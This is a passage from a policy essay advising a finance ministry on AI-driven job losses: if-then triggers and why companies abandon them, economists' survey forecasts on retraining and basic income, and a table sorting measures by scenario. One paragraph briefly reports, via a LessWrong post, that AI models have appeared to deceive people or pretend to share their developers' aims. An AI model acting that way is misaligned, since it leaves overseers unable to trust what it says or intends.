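He doesn't think they suit every risk. Where harm builds up through many small events, he suggests it may be better to notice the problem and respond than to commit in advance. Job losses mostly build up this way, which gives the ministry a reason to use triggers for starting its preparations rather than write the whole response in 2026.

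A company can also take back a voluntary commitment. Anthropic's early policy committed it to pausing deployment and development when its protections weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Carnegie Endowment paper had already warned that voluntary commitments shouldn't be expected to stop companies racing for large commercial opportunities, and it suggested "escape clauses" for a developer whose less careful rivals were catching up. Such a clause is more honest than an unconditional promise, but if every leading company has one, the commitments could all lapse when competition is most intense.

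People can also forget what would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI model that appears to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now done or nearly done all of these things, so companies should pause as if they had committed to it. Someone who set those triggers might reasonably have revised them after learning more, since a model that deceives a researcher in a test isn't necessarily dangerous. But if the triggers had been published in 2020, companies would at least have had to explain the revision.

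A government can make its own triggers harder to abandon. It can put them in law, so that dropping one takes a public vote, and have an independent statistics office announce when an indicator crosses its threshold. It can also set aside the first year of payments in a reserve fund. None of this binds a future parliament, but it would make withdrawal visible and politically damaging.

### Whether retraining is robust or merely familiar

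The ministry also has to choose which measures to prepare. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists judged six policies separately and gave the most support to retraining for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. About 72% were in favour and 20% against. They forecast that, with rapid AI progress, retraining would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2030 and one point, or 2.76 million people, to labour force participation. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy.

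| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists against | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 19.9% | |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |

A tax on the computing power that AI uses was also unpopular, with 45.9% of economists opposed. The economists expected a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, to lower participation by two points. They didn't expect any other policy in the survey to lower it by much. Retraining had the largest forecast effect on growth, tied with a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure.

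These are forecasts, not results from trials. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030, and they expect retraining to reverse less than a third of that fall. Retraining could still be well worth the money, but a ministry that offered nothing else would leave most of the fall in place.

Whether retraining pays off also depends on the timeline. Suppose a course costs 10,000, including lost wages, and raises a person's pay by 4,000 a year. It pays for itself after two and a half years, so if firms automate the new job after two, the person has lost 2,000. If AI takes over the job in 2034, someone who finishes the course in 2028 comes out ahead, but someone who finishes in 2033 does not. If the forecast is wrong, people lose less on short courses, and on courses for work that needs physical skill as well as judgement, as long as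 robotics continues to lag.

Growiec and colleagues compare three stages, in which AI is a tool for people, then does some essential tasks alone, and finally does all of them. Retraining makes sense in the first two stages, because employers still need people and some workers have the wrong skills. It stops working in the last stage, because income goes increasingly to the owners of computing hardware and robots, and retraining doesn't give workers a share of either. Growiec and colleagues conclude that lasting reductions in inequality would then require giving people shares in capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

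The survey respondents' low opinion of basic income is better evidence about whether to introduce it soon than about whether to have it ready for a much larger change, because the survey asked about policies in 2030. A two-point fall in labor force participation is a serious drawback when employers need those workers, but it matters much less if AI can do the work.

Retraining is therefore robust across small and moderate changes, but merely familiar as an answer to the largest one.

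### What to start first

The next table applies the same test to other measures, sorting them by whether they would be worth their cost in the three scenarios from the ministry's earlier table of losses. The entries are judgements, and a country with different institutions might change several of them.

| Measure | Little change | One industrial revolution | Ten industrial revolutions | What to do now |
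|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use and jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Start |
| Officials who can test AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Start |
| Short retraining courses | Yes | Yes | Little use | Start |
| Payment system | In recessions | Yes | Yes | Design and legislate |
| Draft laws for capital taxes and a public investment fund | Small loss | Perhaps | Yes | Draft |
| Basic income for everyone | Large loss | Probably not | Yes | Set a trigger |

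**Data and testing** come first because every other decision depends on them. The ministry can't use a trigger without the figures it is based on. A government's own testers would be useful even if AI progress stalled, since schools and hospitals would still buy AI products and need to know whether they worked.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue more broadly for building this kind of capacity before anyone knows which rules will be necessary. They want governments to require reports from the leading AI companies, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies and develop the ability to test models before release. They also want legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. The Centre for Future Generations worries instead that early rules such as the AI Act could commit institutions to a path that doesn't fit how AI develops. Definitions that are easy to update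 would reduce that risk.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection, but less so for the compulsory testing they also include, which could delay a product. They also argue that if AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing. This goes too far, since a government can't tell in advance which measures will improve the odds, and some would worsen them. The argument is much stronger for measures that a government can reverse and that would do little harm if AI turns out to be unimportant.

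The next step is inexpensive preparation that leaves later choices open. A payment system that can pay any group any amount would work for relief in a normal recession, temporary support for office workers or a basic income, and building it doesn't commit the ministry to any of them. Drafting a tax on capital would take a few officials' time, but imposing one now could discourage investment, and the change it is meant for may not happen.

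A public investment fund needs to start earlier than most other measures for the largest change. If income shifts from workers to the owners of AI and hardware, shares in AI and hardware companies will probably become more expensive as investors notice the shift. A fund that bought shares before then would gain most in the scenario where the ministry most needed the money. This matters particularly in countries without leading AI companies, because much of the income would go to foreign owners whom those countries may be unable to tax. But the fund could lose a lot if AI disappointed investors, so it should start small and hold many other assets.

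Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorted policy ideas by how strongly AI might affect the economy. For nearly all scenarios, it listed training grants, tax incentives to keep and retrain workers, and faster permits for AI infrastructure. For moderate disruption, it added help for displaced workers and taxes on computing or AI output. For the fastest change, it suggested public funds with stakes in AI and new sources of tax revenue. Anthropic sells AI and needs data centres, so it would benefit from faster permits and delayed taxes on its products. A finance ministry could reasonably leave faster permits out of the measures that help everyone.

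**Costly measures for the largest change** should mostly wait for a trigger. Suppose a basic income would cost 300 billion a year and the largest change has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years. Introducing the basic income ten years early would cost 3,000 billion, while preparing the payment system and draft law might cost 3 billion. Waiting is safe only if the government can raise the money then, and taxes on wages may not be enough. The ministry should therefore work out now which taxes would pay for a basic income, even if it doesn't expect to need one.
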